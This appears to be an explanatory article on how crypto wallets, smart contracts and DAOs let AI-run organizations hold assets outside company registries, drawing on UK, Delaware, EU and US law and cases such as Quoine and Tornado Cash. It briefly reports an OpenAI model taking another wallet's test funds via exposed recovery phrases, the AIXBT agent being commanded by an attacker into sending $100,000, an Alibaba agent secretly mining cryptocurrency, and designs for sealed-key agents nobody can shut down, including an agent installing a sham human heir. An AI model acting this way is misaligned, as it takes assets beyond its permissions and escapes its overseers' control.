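# Crypto wallets and decentralized autonomous organizations as structures outside company registries

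## What a company registry records and what a blockchain records

A company registry is a public office that keeps the official list of companies in a country or state and the documents they must file. A blockchain is a ledger of payments and other transactions that many computers maintain jointly, with no office in charge. People who want to know how a business group is structured usually start with registries, because every company in the group had to file with one.

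In an AI-run organization, AI systems mainly make the operating decisions, regardless of who formally owns it. Such an organization could form companies in the ordinary way, but it could also hold money and make arrangements on a blockchain without filing anything. Would it then need to appear in any company registry?

Software was moving large sums long before blockchains, in automated trading for example, but always through accounts in the name of a person or company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that Bitcoin removed this requirement, so that a program could control wealth "in its own right". The essay still proposes housing such a program in a registered limited liability company (LLC) with no members, to gain the benefits of registration.

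### What registration gives a company

Under section 16 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, registration makes a company's founders and later members "a body corporate by the name stated in the certificate of incorporation". According to the Act's official notes, the company is then a legal person, distinct from the members who own it and the directors who manage it. This legal personality allows the company to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

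Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation hold property, borrow, sign contracts, go to court and act as the incorporator of other corporations. The last power matters to anyone counting entities because one company can create a second and the second a third, though each new company adds a filing.

Registration usually brings limited liability too. Under the Delaware Code, stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless the certificate provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. A lender can therefore normally pursue only the company's assets. If people run a business together without registering, a court may treat them as partners, each liable for the business's debts. A corporation also lasts indefinitely by default, and it keeps its contracts and property when its owners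 die or sell their shares.

A Delaware certificate must also give a name that differs from the others on the state's records, a registered office in the state, and a registered agent there who accepts legal papers. These details are public, so a creditor knows whom to sue and where to send the claim.

### What an outsider can read in a registry

Companies House, the UK registry, presents disclosure as a condition of limited liability. Anyone can search the register for free and find a company's registered office, its annual accounts, and each director's name, nationality, and month and year of birth. The register also lists "people with significant control" and how they control the company. Directors and controllers must verify their identity. Their home addresses and full dates of birth stay private, and some controllers at risk can keep all their details off the public register. Information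 about a company's officers remains available for 20 years after the company dissolves.

Delaware requires much less. Its certificate must contain the company's name, its agent, its share structure, the incorporator's name and mailing address, and a purpose, for which "any lawful act or activity" is enough. It must name the first directors only if the incorporator's powers end on filing. It need not name the stockholders, and the incorporator may be a corporation.

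Neither set of requirements produces a record of how a corporate group is structured. Accounts sometimes list subsidiaries, but otherwise an outsider has to piece the group together by finding the same controller, director or address in many separate filings.

Separate registers list beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control an entity, and governments have spent the past few years closing these registers to the public. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) traces this history in the EU. A 2015 directive required member states to set up the registers but let members of the public use them only if they could prove a "legitimate interest", which it did not define. A 2018 amendment dropped that condition. In November 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the amendment because open access let a potentially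 unlimited number of people look into an owner's finances. At least eight countries suspended public access immediately.

Transparency International campaigns for open registers, so its judgment of the ruling is predictable, but its examples show how the registers were useful. In 2018 its Czech branch used Slovakia's register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies deregistered there than registered, for the first time in the country's history. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that some owners chose to close a company rather than have their names published.

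The Court of Justice of the European Union has since extended its reasoning from owners to shareholders. Latvia had published online the names, identification numbers and holdings of all shareholders in public limited companies, and users could download them in bulk without identifying themselves. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the court held that EU law forbids such disclosure where access carries no conditions. Member states have been slow to introduce even conditional access. Abbott Pugh reports in *Two months on* (2026) that the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of them in September 2026, because they had missed deadlines for new rules on who may see owner registers or had failed to notify the Commission of their changes.

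The United States has gone further in the same direction. The Corporate Transparency Act had required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, which made the data available to authorities but not the public. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced both a final rule permanently exempting American companies and FinCEN's decision to delete the data it holds on US persons. Foreign companies registered in the country must still report their foreign owners. A Delaware corporation can therefore exist without its owners' names appearing in either the state certificate or the federal database. Registration is still evidence that a company exists, but it is a much less dependable guide to who owns or controls it, and any comparison with blockchains should take that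 into account.

### How a blockchain records a transfer

Digital money is easy to build if everybody trusts one company to keep the list of balances, as in Bayern's example of Amazon gift cards. Without such a company, a stranger might forge a payment order in someone else's name. An owner might also double spend by promising the same coin to two people at once, with no referee to decide who got it.

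Cryptographic keys deal with forgery. Take Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments. As its documentation explains in *Ethereum accounts*, a user's software picks a random number, the private key, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. From this it computes a second number, the public key. It then runs the public key through a hash function, which scrambles any input into an output of fixed length, and keeps the last 20 bytes:

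private key → public key → address = last 20 bytes of Keccak-256(public key)

Each step in deriving an address from a private key is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The resulting address, written with "0x" in front, is an identifier that can send and receive assets. Its twenty bytes allow 2^160 different addresses, roughly 1.5 × 10^48, so two people who choose their keys at random will in practice never get the same one. Delaware has to compare each proposed company name with the names already on its records, whereas Ethereum users need nobody to check for duplicates, which is a large part of why the system can work without a registrar. Creating an address costs nothing, and the address does not appear on the ledger until a transaction involves it.

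Suppose Alice's address holds 10 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and she wants to send 2 to Bob. She uses a wallet, which is software or hardware that holds the private keys that control one or more addresses. The transfer works as follows.

1. The wallet composes a transaction, a short message containing Bob's address, the amount, the fee Alice is willing to pay, and a counter of the transactions her address has already sent.
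2. It signs the message, computing from the message and the private key a number that only a holder of that key could have produced.
3. It sends message and signature out to the network. The receiving computers recover Alice's public key from the signature, derive her address from that, and check that the address holds enough ether and that the counter is right. Because of the counter, Bob cannot rebroadcast the same message and collect twice.
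4. One of the computers adds the transaction to a block, the next batch of ledger entries, and the others check and accept the block.
5. Alice's balance falls to 8 ether less the fee, Bob's rises by 2, and Alice's counter goes up by one.

The ledger now holds two addresses, an amount, a fee and a time. It has no field for who Alice and Bob are or what the payment was for.

Agreement on a single order of blocks prevents double spending. In Bitcoin, participants earn the right to add records by using computing power, and if two versions of the history conflict, participants accept the one with the most computing power behind it. Ethereum originally worked in a similar way but now relies on validators, who put up ether as a stake. Bayern noted as early as 2014 that Bitcoin was less decentralized in practice than in design, since its users relied on a small group of developers for the software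 and for data confirming which history was authoritative. However, those developers did not decide who could open an address.

Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* likens the private key to a password and the address to an account number that one can share. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a bank can identify its customer another way and reset the password, whereas on a blockchain only the key gives control of the account. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), list the ability to create accounts and move funds "without registration or identification" among the defining features of cryptocurrencies. None of the five steps requires a human key-holder, and AI agents (systems that plan and act through software tools with little human input at each step) already operate wallets.

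### Unspent outputs and account balances

Bitcoin and Ethereum keep their books differently, and the difference affects how much an observer can infer.

Ethereum's ledger stores a running balance for each address, much as a bank does. Bitcoin's ledger instead records outputs, each of which is an amount that a particular key can unlock. A transaction must spend an output whole. If Alice has an output of 3 bitcoin at one address and an output of 4 at another, and she owes Bob 5, her wallet builds a transaction that spends both outputs and creates two new ones. Bob gets 5 bitcoin, and Alice gets 2 in change, less a small fee, often at a new address. Her wallet calculates her balance by adding up the unspent outputs her keys can unlock.

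This arrangement may reveal more than Alice intends. Each input needs its own signature, so whoever built the transaction probably held the keys to both old addresses, and probably controls the change address too. Clustering, the grouping of addresses under common control, starts from inferences like these. A plain Ethereum payment does not support them because it has a single sender and no change. However, an Ethereum user who keeps to one address builds up a whole financial history under it.

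### Tokens and stablecoins

Some Ethereum accounts have no private key. They belong to smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that hold assets and move them by fixed rules. Most tokens are entries in a table, kept by a smart contract, that lists the amount each address holds. When someone sends a token, the contract lowers the sender's entry and raises the recipient's. A token can stand for almost anything its creators choose, including a vote. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts and usually changes those rules by token votes.

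A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, usually because a company issues it and holds reserves against it. An organization with bills in dollars has reason to prefer stablecoins to ether, whose price swings. Marino and Juels, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), point out that stablecoin contracts allow particular addresses to be blocked and funds to be frozen or confiscated. They also observe that money launderers still use stablecoins, which suggests that these powers have limits. But an organization that keeps its savings in stablecoins depends on the company that issues them, which could cut it off even if the organization has never registered anything itself.

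### The two records side by side

| | Company registry | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| What creates an entry | A filing with a state office | A transaction with a valid signature |
| Identifier | A name and an official address | An address computed from a random number |
| People it names | Directors and controllers in the UK; often only an incorporator and an agent on a Delaware certificate | None |
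| Money | Annual accounts in the UK; no payments on a Delaware certificate | Every transfer, with amount, time and both addresses |
| Legal effect | Legal personality, usually limited liability | None of its own |
| Later changes | Officials can correct, restrict or delete entries | Past entries stay |

Anyone or anything that can keep a number secret can hold and send money on a blockchain without a registry entry. Arrangements with other people are harder, because an address cannot sign a lease or answer a lawsuit, and it does not protect the people behind it from the organization's debts.

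Company registries and public blockchains record nearly complementary information. The Court of Justice was concerned that anyone could use Latvia's shareholder data to build up a picture of a named person's wealth and investments. A public blockchain gives a far more detailed picture of each address, including every payment, but doesn't name the owner. If someone connects an address to a person or company, they also connect its entire history, which no registrar can remove.

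## Wallets: control of assets without a named owner

Anyone who can produce a valid signature for a blockchain address can spend the assets there, whether or not they are entitled to them. Discussions of AI agents with wallets often confuse control with entitlement. The assumption that software with its own money no longer depends on the human who runs it adds to the confusion.

Suppose Alice runs a trading program on a rented server and stores the private key to an address in a file next to it. The program has technical control of the ether at that address because it can sign transfers. Alice also has technical control because she can open the file, and so would a burglar who copied it. Ownership depends on property law, which would ordinarily treat Alice as the owner and the burglar as a thief, although both hold the same key. The program's independence depends on what Alice can still do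 to it. She can rewrite it, empty the address herself or stop paying for the server, so it has hardly any independence.

Software can also control assets that its operator has no claim to. In *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds*, Jones (2026) reported that an OpenAI research model got into another wallet using publicly exposed recovery phrases, which are lists of words that can be used to rebuild a wallet's private keys. The funds were on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose ether has no market value, but real ether would have moved in the same way because the network does not distinguish a rightful signer from anyone else with the keys.

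Technical control also depends on the security of the signature scheme. Anyone who could forge a signature would control an address without having its key. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but they did not name the algorithms. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says Bitcoin Is Safe* that US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat from such discoveries.

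### Bayern's independently wealthy software

Bayern's claim that software can control wealth "in its own right" was about control and independence. The essay's main example is a program that runs unsupervised, like a computer virus, but does something useful, such as storing backup copies of people's data. Customers pay bitcoin to the program's address. The program spends the bitcoin on the disk space and computing power it needs, and its own code determines what to buy.

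A program could also provide physical services. One that runs a network of vending machines, for example, could hire someone to install or restock a machine, verify the work, and send the fee. Bayern suggests that some programmers would build such a business and give up the profit because they enjoy the challenge, and that customers might help fund a service that can charge less because it has no owner to enrich.

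Bayern concedes that Bitcoin was not strictly necessary for software to control assets without a named owner. Software could use a stolen identity to open a bank account, or a bank could decide to treat whoever knows a passcode as the account's owner. Bitcoin made this easy by removing the need for a bank, which would normally ask for the customer's name. The idea of an ownerless business also predates Bitcoin. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares.

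None of this makes the program an owner. Bayern writes only that the software has wealth in a "functionally meaningful sense" and acts "as if" it were in business for itself. The essay's proposal to house the program in a company also makes most sense if the program cannot own property or make contracts alone. Bayern cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, which treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, if Alice's program earns 2 ether, the earnings are Alice's.

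Liability is harder to assign when a program has no identifiable user. Bayern suggests that a court might hold the original designer liable for negligence in releasing a dangerous system, or might even let a victim sue the system itself, provided somebody could enforce the judgment by breaking into the machine and seizing the private keys. In a suit against the system, the victim would be paid if the court could take control of the assets, regardless of who owned them on paper.

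### What the law makes of control

English law traditionally divided personal property into things in possession (physical objects) and things in action (rights, such as debts, that the holder can enforce only by making a legal claim). A bitcoin fits neither category because it is not a physical object or a claim against anyone. UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) allows a thing, digital or otherwise, to be property even though it falls outside both categories. The Act has applied in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland since 2 December 2025.

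The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, had proposed the change. According to its *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, courts were already moving in this direction, and the Act removes the remaining doubt. A note by the European Audiovisual Observatory lists the marks of property: other people can identify it, its holder can transfer it, somebody can control it exclusively, and people want it. The note also predicts that owners of digital assets will be able to obtain injunctions and damages, and to see thieves prosecuted.

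Exclusive control therefore helps to show that a token is property, but not who owns it. Prosecuting someone for stealing bitcoin would make no sense if whoever held the key automatically owned the coins. The Act contains no rule for deciding who owns a token.

American law goes into much more detail about control. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model commercial law that each state enacts for itself, and its 2022 amendments added an Article 12 on "controllable electronic records", a category that takes in cryptocurrencies. The law firm KJK's *New York Adopts 2022 UCC Amendments* (2026) describes control of such a record as analogous to possession of a physical object. New York's test is set out in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026). A person has control if the record, or the system that stores it, gives that person

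- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record,
- the exclusive power to stop others from doing so and to transfer control to someone else, and
- a ready way to identify itself as the holder of these powers.

A cryptographic key is enough to meet the last requirement, so the person need not give a name. New York's commercial law thus in effect recognizes anonymous wallets. The test also depends on what a person can do with the record, not how they obtained it, so a burglar with Alice's key could pass it.

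On an ordinary reading, an AI agent could not have control, because only a "person" can. The code's general definition of that term, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly in *810 ILCS 5/1-201*, covers individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, associations, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity". A lawyer might try to argue that the final phrase includes an AI agent, but everything listed before it is a human being, a group of human beings, or a body that the law already recognizes.

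Neither statute directly settles what happens to an asset controlled by something other than a legal person, and the answer probably depends on the people involved. If Alice can reach the key, she has control in the legal sense and the agent is her tool. The agent has no legal capacity to receive a gift, so if a stranger sent it one, a court would have to decide whether the gift went to Alice or never took effect. If nobody can reach the key, nobody has control under Article 12, but that alone doesn't extinguish anyone's title, so the previous owner may still own the asset, just as someone still owns a ring lost at sea.

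### When several people, or a company, hold the keys

The addresses described so far each have one key. Groups that don't want to trust a single key-holder can use a shared-signature wallet, or multisig, which requires signatures from a set number of its keys before it releases assets. For example, if Alice, Bob and an AI agent each hold one key to a wallet that requires two, any two of them can release its assets together.

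1. The agent drafts a payment and signs it.
2. Alice and Bob each see the draft, and either of them can add a second signature.
3. The network, or on Ethereum usually a smart contract that holds the funds, checks that two of the three listed keys have signed.
4. The payment goes through. With only one signature, nothing moves.

The agent in this arrangement can propose payments but can't make one alone, while Alice and Bob together can pay anyone without it. The protection depends on different parties holding the keys. If Alice secretly holds Bob's key as well as her own, she controls the wallet, and an outsider who sees two valid signatures can't tell that one person made both.

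Under New York's version of Article 12, a power can be "exclusive" even if two people share it, so two partners who must both sign can each have control. But if Alice needs Bob's signature and Bob can act without hers, Alice doesn't have control. The statute has no express rule for a wallet whose required second signature comes from an AI agent. A person can still have control when the system includes "a protocol programmed to cause a change", such as an automatic transfer. A court could treat the agent's signature as part of such a protocol, although the word fits a fixed spending limit better than it fits a model that evaluates each payment individually.

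In a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange keeps the keys. The customer logs in and requests a payment, and the company signs it. Under New York law, a customer who holds no key can still have control of the asset if the company acknowledges that it holds the asset on the customer's behalf. That acknowledgement alone does not oblige the company to do anything for the customer, whose protection has to come from their contract or from other law.

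Marino and Juels count custodial wallets among the few places where governments can exert control over cryptocurrency, because regulators can require the companies behind them to identify customers. An AI-run organization that uses one reintroduces the intermediary that Bayern's program did without. The company's private records contain the organization's name, or the name of a person fronting for it, and the company can refuse to sign transactions.

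### Who held the keys in some well-known cases

Truth Terminal is the most famous AI with a fortune, but it is a poor example of software controlling one. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it from an open AI model, Llama 70B, and let it post on the social network X. In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes how the money arrived. The investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot about $50,000 in bitcoin. Later, an unknown person created a token, GOAT, based on a joke religion the bot kept posting about. Another user asked the bot for an address where people could send it some GOAT, and it replied with one. When GOAT reached $0.52, the roughly 1.93 million tokens at that address were worth just over $1 million.

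The price then plunged after someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. Buyers evidently cared whether the author was an AI. The wallet, however, had been under human control all along. Lazar notes that people kept trying to trick the bot into sending them money, and that this was pointless because it "can only act through Ayrey". Ayrey also influenced the posts by selecting among branches of the model's output, as he explains in an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Marino and Juels's description of Truth Terminal as the best-known agent to transact autonomously in cryptocurrency.

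IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in a cryptocurrency wiki and so not the strongest source, quotes Ayrey as writing that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". He also held 1.25 million GOAT himself. The news aggregator CryptoRank reports that the transfer was planned because AI agents are not legal entities and because lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a large tax bill on their paper value. The tax problem would hardly arise if the law already regarded the bot, and not Ayrey, as the owner. Ayrey himself sold part of the holdings, and Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports his condition that the buyer hold the tokens "responsibly".

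Two other agents had much more direct control of their funds, as their losses show. AIXBT, a popular agent, sent about $100,000 of ether from its wallet to an attacker who had fed it commands. Lobstar Wilde, built with the agent software OpenClaw, was supposed to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Marino and Juels, who report both cases, point out that a mistaken blockchain payment, unlike many bank payments, cannot be reversed. Having Ayrey between Truth Terminal and its wallet seems to limit the bot, but it also blocked the kind of attack used on AIXBT.

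Marino and Juels call AIXBT an owner of ether, a natural shorthand that goes further than the facts. Handling ether doesn't make AIXBT its owner, just as a vending machine doesn't own the coins it takes and gives as change. Acting without permission doesn't make an agent independent either. Marino and Juels also mention an agent at Alibaba that, without being told to, opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by supplying computing power). It was still under development by Alibaba's researchers, who discovered what it was doing.

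### Sealed keys and the off switch

This supports an objection to Bayern's picture. A wallet automates payments but does not make software autonomous, because the software still runs on somebody's computer and that person can switch it off. Alice's program might hold a million dollars and still be unable to do anything if Alice decides not to pay the server bill.

Research on agents that run on decentralized hardware describes how an agent can control its own private key. Some processors contain a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. A program running there can generate a private key and keep it inside. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can then extract the key or sign in the agent's place. Allen and colleagues add that such hardware can certify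 which program it is running, so outsiders don't have to trust the deployer, though they caution that the guarantees come with "important provisos".

To keep running, an agent with a sealed key also needs a network of independent operators who sell computing power, so that no single operator can shut it down. The agent pays them from its wallet out of what it earns. In Hu and Fangting's account, the agent's autonomy comes from its hosting and not from a policy that anybody chose. It stops only when its money runs out, and anyone who later adds funds to its wallet can restart it.

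The main real example in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 on a blockchain that uses protected hardware. Its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to pay for their running costs, and create successor agents. The paper cites a study of the system in which some agents survived market pressure and others went extinct. This is decent evidence that software can run a wallet and cover its running costs for a time, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have stopped these agents, because market failure doesn't test that. The paper is also a work of speculative design, a genre that invents objects from possible futures to explore those futures, so its more dramatic claims need separate support.

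Even as Hu and Fangting describe them, agents of this kind usually have a human behind them. The deployer keeps a set of owner keys, sets the agent's objective and collects the surplus, and so may be within reach even when the key that signs payments is not. The agent also relies on companies that supply AI models, makers of the protected hardware, and operators of the computing network. Hu and Fangting accept that outsiders could put pressure on it, for instance if websites delisted it or a stablecoin issuer froze its funds. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" but leave open which such threats are realistic, and they observe that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized only in name. Whether anyone can shut down a particular agent depends mainly on who holds the owner keys, who can update the program, and how many of its hosts are independent of each other.

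The strongest case for independence arises without anyone planning it, when an agent's owner dies or loses the owner keys, or the DAO that owned it gradually disbands. The agent keeps running because the blockchain has no record of the change. Bayern's remedy of seizing the keys would fail against properly sealed hardware. Hu and Fangting compare such agents to feral animals and borrow from wildlife law, under which a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone captures it. By analogy, whoever regained control of an abandoned agent would become its owner, so in this case control would determine ownership. A court might reject the analogy, however, and favor the dead owner's heirs.

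To explore what rules might prevent abandonment, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. They then looked for ways to defeat it. Attackers could bribe witnesses to certify that a living owner was dead, and so take over her agents. More identity checks made this harder, but also made a convincing false identity more valuable. In the last round, an agent hired people to pass the checks and installed a sham human as its own heir, which left it with valid paperwork and an owner nobody could arrange to meet.

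## Smart contracts: agreements carried out by code

An organization with a wallet can pay its suppliers, but a supplier who can't tell who is behind an address has little reason to work before being paid. The organization has just as little reason to pay a stranger in advance. A smart contract can hold the money and release it according to rules that both sides can read beforehand. If the code allows no updates, neither side can change those rules.

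### A $1,000 purchase in code

A smart contract's address has no private key, so assets sent there can leave only in the ways its code allows. For example, suppose Alice buys a used server from Bob for $1,000 and pays in a dollar stablecoin.

1. Bob puts a contract on Ethereum. Its code contains Alice's address, Bob's address, the price, the address of the delivery company that will report the server's arrival, and a deadline 14 days after payment.
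2. Alice reads the code, or has someone read it for her, and sends it 1,000 of her 1,500 stablecoins. The stablecoin's own table now shows 500 for Alice and 1,000 for the escrow contract.
3. Bob sees the 1,000 on the public ledger and ships the server.
4. On day 6 the delivery company sends the contract a signed transaction reporting the delivery. The code checks that it came from the right address and that the deadline has not passed.
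5. The code transfers the 1,000 to Bob. If no report arrives by the end of day 14, Alice can claim a refund and the code returns the 1,000 to her.

Alice has to claim the refund because a smart contract runs only when somebody sends it a transaction.

Without the escrow, one of them would have to go first. If Alice paid and Bob kept the money without shipping, she would have to sue him. She would need his name, a court with power over him, and a claim big enough to justify the cost, and a $1,000 claim against someone in another country is rarely big enough. Bob would face the same problem if he shipped first and Alice didn't pay. With the escrow, Bob gains nothing by failing to ship and Alice can't keep both the server and the money, so neither needs a court for the most common kinds of default.

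Card companies and escrow agents have long offered similar protection, but they choose their customers. Anyone can use the code, and an AI agent could take Alice's place without any change to it. But the arrangement has drawbacks. Alice's money sits idle for up to two weeks, and a programming mistake could trap it or let a thief take it. The stablecoin's issuer could also freeze the escrow address, and then nobody would get paid.

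### The oracle problem

The sale depends on the delivery company's report because a smart contract can read the ledger but can't detect a parcel's arrival at Alice's door or look it up on a website. Every computer that checks Ethereum's transactions reruns the code and has to reach the same result. If the code consulted a website, two computers might get different answers and record different owners for the money. Somebody therefore has to put outside facts on the blockchain in a transaction.

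A service that does this is called an oracle. The oracle problem is that the code can verify who sent a report but not whether it is true, so whoever controls the delivery company's key in effect controls the $1,000. Bob could pay a dishonest employee $200 to report a delivery that never happened and still keep $800. Requiring matching reports from three out of five companies would make bribery more expensive, but it wouldn't help much if all five relied on the same faulty tracking database.

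Some trades need no oracle. If Alice swaps 1,000 stablecoins for another token, the code can ensure that either both transfers happen or neither does. It can also check some digital work, such as a file that has to match a known fingerprint. So smart contracts are much better suited to trading tokens than to buying servers.

### The same purchase with a disputed delivery

Now suppose the box arrives on day 6, the delivery company truthfully reports it, and Bob gets his $1,000. Alice opens the box and finds half the memory missing, which will cost $300 to replace. A court could compare the server with Bob's description and order him to pay her $300. The escrow contract can't help her because its balance is zero, it has no rule for partial refunds, and no program can test whether a box of hardware is "as described".

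A more careful design would hold the money for three more days and let Alice object. It would also name an arbitrator, Carol, who could divide the money. If Carol decides on $300 for Alice and $700 for Bob, the code pays those amounts at once, whereas many courts can't guarantee immediate payment. But a person still has to make the decision. Carol needs evidence, both sides need to trust her, and Alice could invent a defect to get a discount. The parties have replaced a public court with a private one, whose rulings are easy to enforce because the code already holds the money.

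Other problems defeat even this version:

- Customs officers hold the parcel for a month. Alice gets her refund on day 14, and later the server arrives too. The code has worked exactly as written and produced a result that neither of them would have agreed to.
- The server's faulty power supply starts a fire that does $50,000 of damage. The contract never held more than $1,000.
- Bob stole the server. The police return it to its owner, and Alice has neither the server nor the money.

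In all of these, somebody needs to find the other party and recover money or goods that the contract doesn't hold.

### Execution and agreement

A smart contract is a program that moves assets, and it need not be a contract in the legal sense, which is an agreement that a court will enforce. Alice could write one that locks up her own savings until January, and there would be no agreement because nobody else is involved. In the server sale, the legal contract is the agreement between Alice and Bob, and the program carries out only the part about payment. Alice can therefore still sue Bob over the missing memory after he has received the $1,000.

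Some American states have passed laws on smart contracts. Under Tennessee's, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because a smart contract executes it. In the sanctions case *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit read such laws as covering two willing parties who use software, not a supposed contract with the software itself.

### Who is bound when programs make the deal

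If an AI agent negotiates the purchase in Alice's place without human review, it is an "electronic agent" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Despite the name, an electronic agent is only a tool, and the person who uses it is the party to the contract.

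The best-known test of this approach is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. The case began with something close to an oracle failure. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making (constantly offering to buy and sell) on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, which lost access to prices from other exchanges, and offers on Quoine's exchange dried up.

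Another trader, B2C2, used a program that normally based its prices on the offers it could see. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04, so the program could keep running if there were too few offers. Quoine's system then automatically bought ether for two customers who had been trading with borrowed ether, and B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would ordinarily have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

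The court held that the trades were binding contracts, although no human on either side knew about them when they happened. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had to accept the results, at least within the limits they had programmed. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which depended partly on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake and exploited it. Since a program has no knowledge in the relevant sense, the majority looked at what Boonen knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he wrote it when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They found that he did not, so Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

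Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have let Quoine undo the trades. Any human trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 itself sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning. Judges can therefore disagree about whether to enforce a deal even when everyone agrees that programs made it by accident. Quoine could reverse the trades only because it kept the accounts, whereas on a public blockchain B2C2 would have had to send the bitcoin back.

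The majority's reasoning relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. By contrast, the developers of an AI agent built on a language model may never have heard of the deal, and its user may have given it only a vague instruction. A court could still ask what the user knew, because the judgment also refers to "the person running the algorithm". It would be harder to decide whether an absurd purchase fell within the limits the user had set. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own", but did not need to develop it for Boonen's program.

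Martin (2025), in *Legal Personhood*, a series on the forum LessWrong, asks what stops AIXBT, the agent that lost $100,000 of ether, from entering a contract itself. It can sign by sending a transaction, and it could put funds in escrow. But Martin recognizes that the real issue is whether a court would treat the agreement as valid and enforceable after a breach. Some of the scholars Martin discusses propose giving AI systems a limited legal status backed by assets set aside for them. They model this on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave trade with and that creditors could claim for the slave's debts. These proposals would mostly need new legislation. An escrow contract already gives a supplier something similar in practice, because the supplier can count on the locked money and nothing else.

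If nobody can find a person behind the program, the rules on electronic agents cannot bind anyone. Alice might have a good claim over the missing memory but no one to sue. If there really were no person on the other side, the code would still pay out, but there would probably be no contract, since a contract needs at least two parties.

### Code that nobody owns

The program in *Van Loon*, Tornado Cash, had no owner. It is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pool many users' deposits. A user deposits 100 ether, for example, receives a secret password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a different address, which makes the money harder to trace. At first, its developers could update the pools, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter, remove or control at least 20 of the contracts.

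Two years later the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash. The department said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit. Six users sued. One had used the service to donate to Ukraine without drawing Russian hackers' attention.

The sanctions law allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The district court accepted that smart contracts were property, but the Fifth Circuit reversed in November 2024. The judges reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that ownership normally includes the right to keep others out. No one could keep anyone out of these pools, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money under the sanctions.

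The Treasury argued that the pools were at least contracts. The district court had agreed, comparing them to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. The appeals judges said that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, unplug it or withdraw the offer, but that the pools had no such owner, so their users had nobody to contract with. The appeals court also rejected the argument that the pools were services, because it considered them tools that people use to perform a service. It did not decide whether Tornado Cash as a whole was an "entity" that the government could sanction.

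In March 2025 OFAC (2025), the Treasury's sanctions office, took Tornado Cash off the list. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports that the department said it acted because of the "novel legal and policy issues" involved. The department then argued that the lawsuit was moot, but the users continued it. In April, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*, a Texas federal judge permanently barred the department from enforcing the sanctions.

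Removing the developers' control over the pools protected the code from sanctions, but it did not protect the developers from prosecution for their own alleged conduct. American prosecutors charged Roman Semenov and Roman Storm with money laundering offenses, and Dutch authorities arrested a third developer, Alexey Pertsev. Semenov also stayed on the sanctions list.

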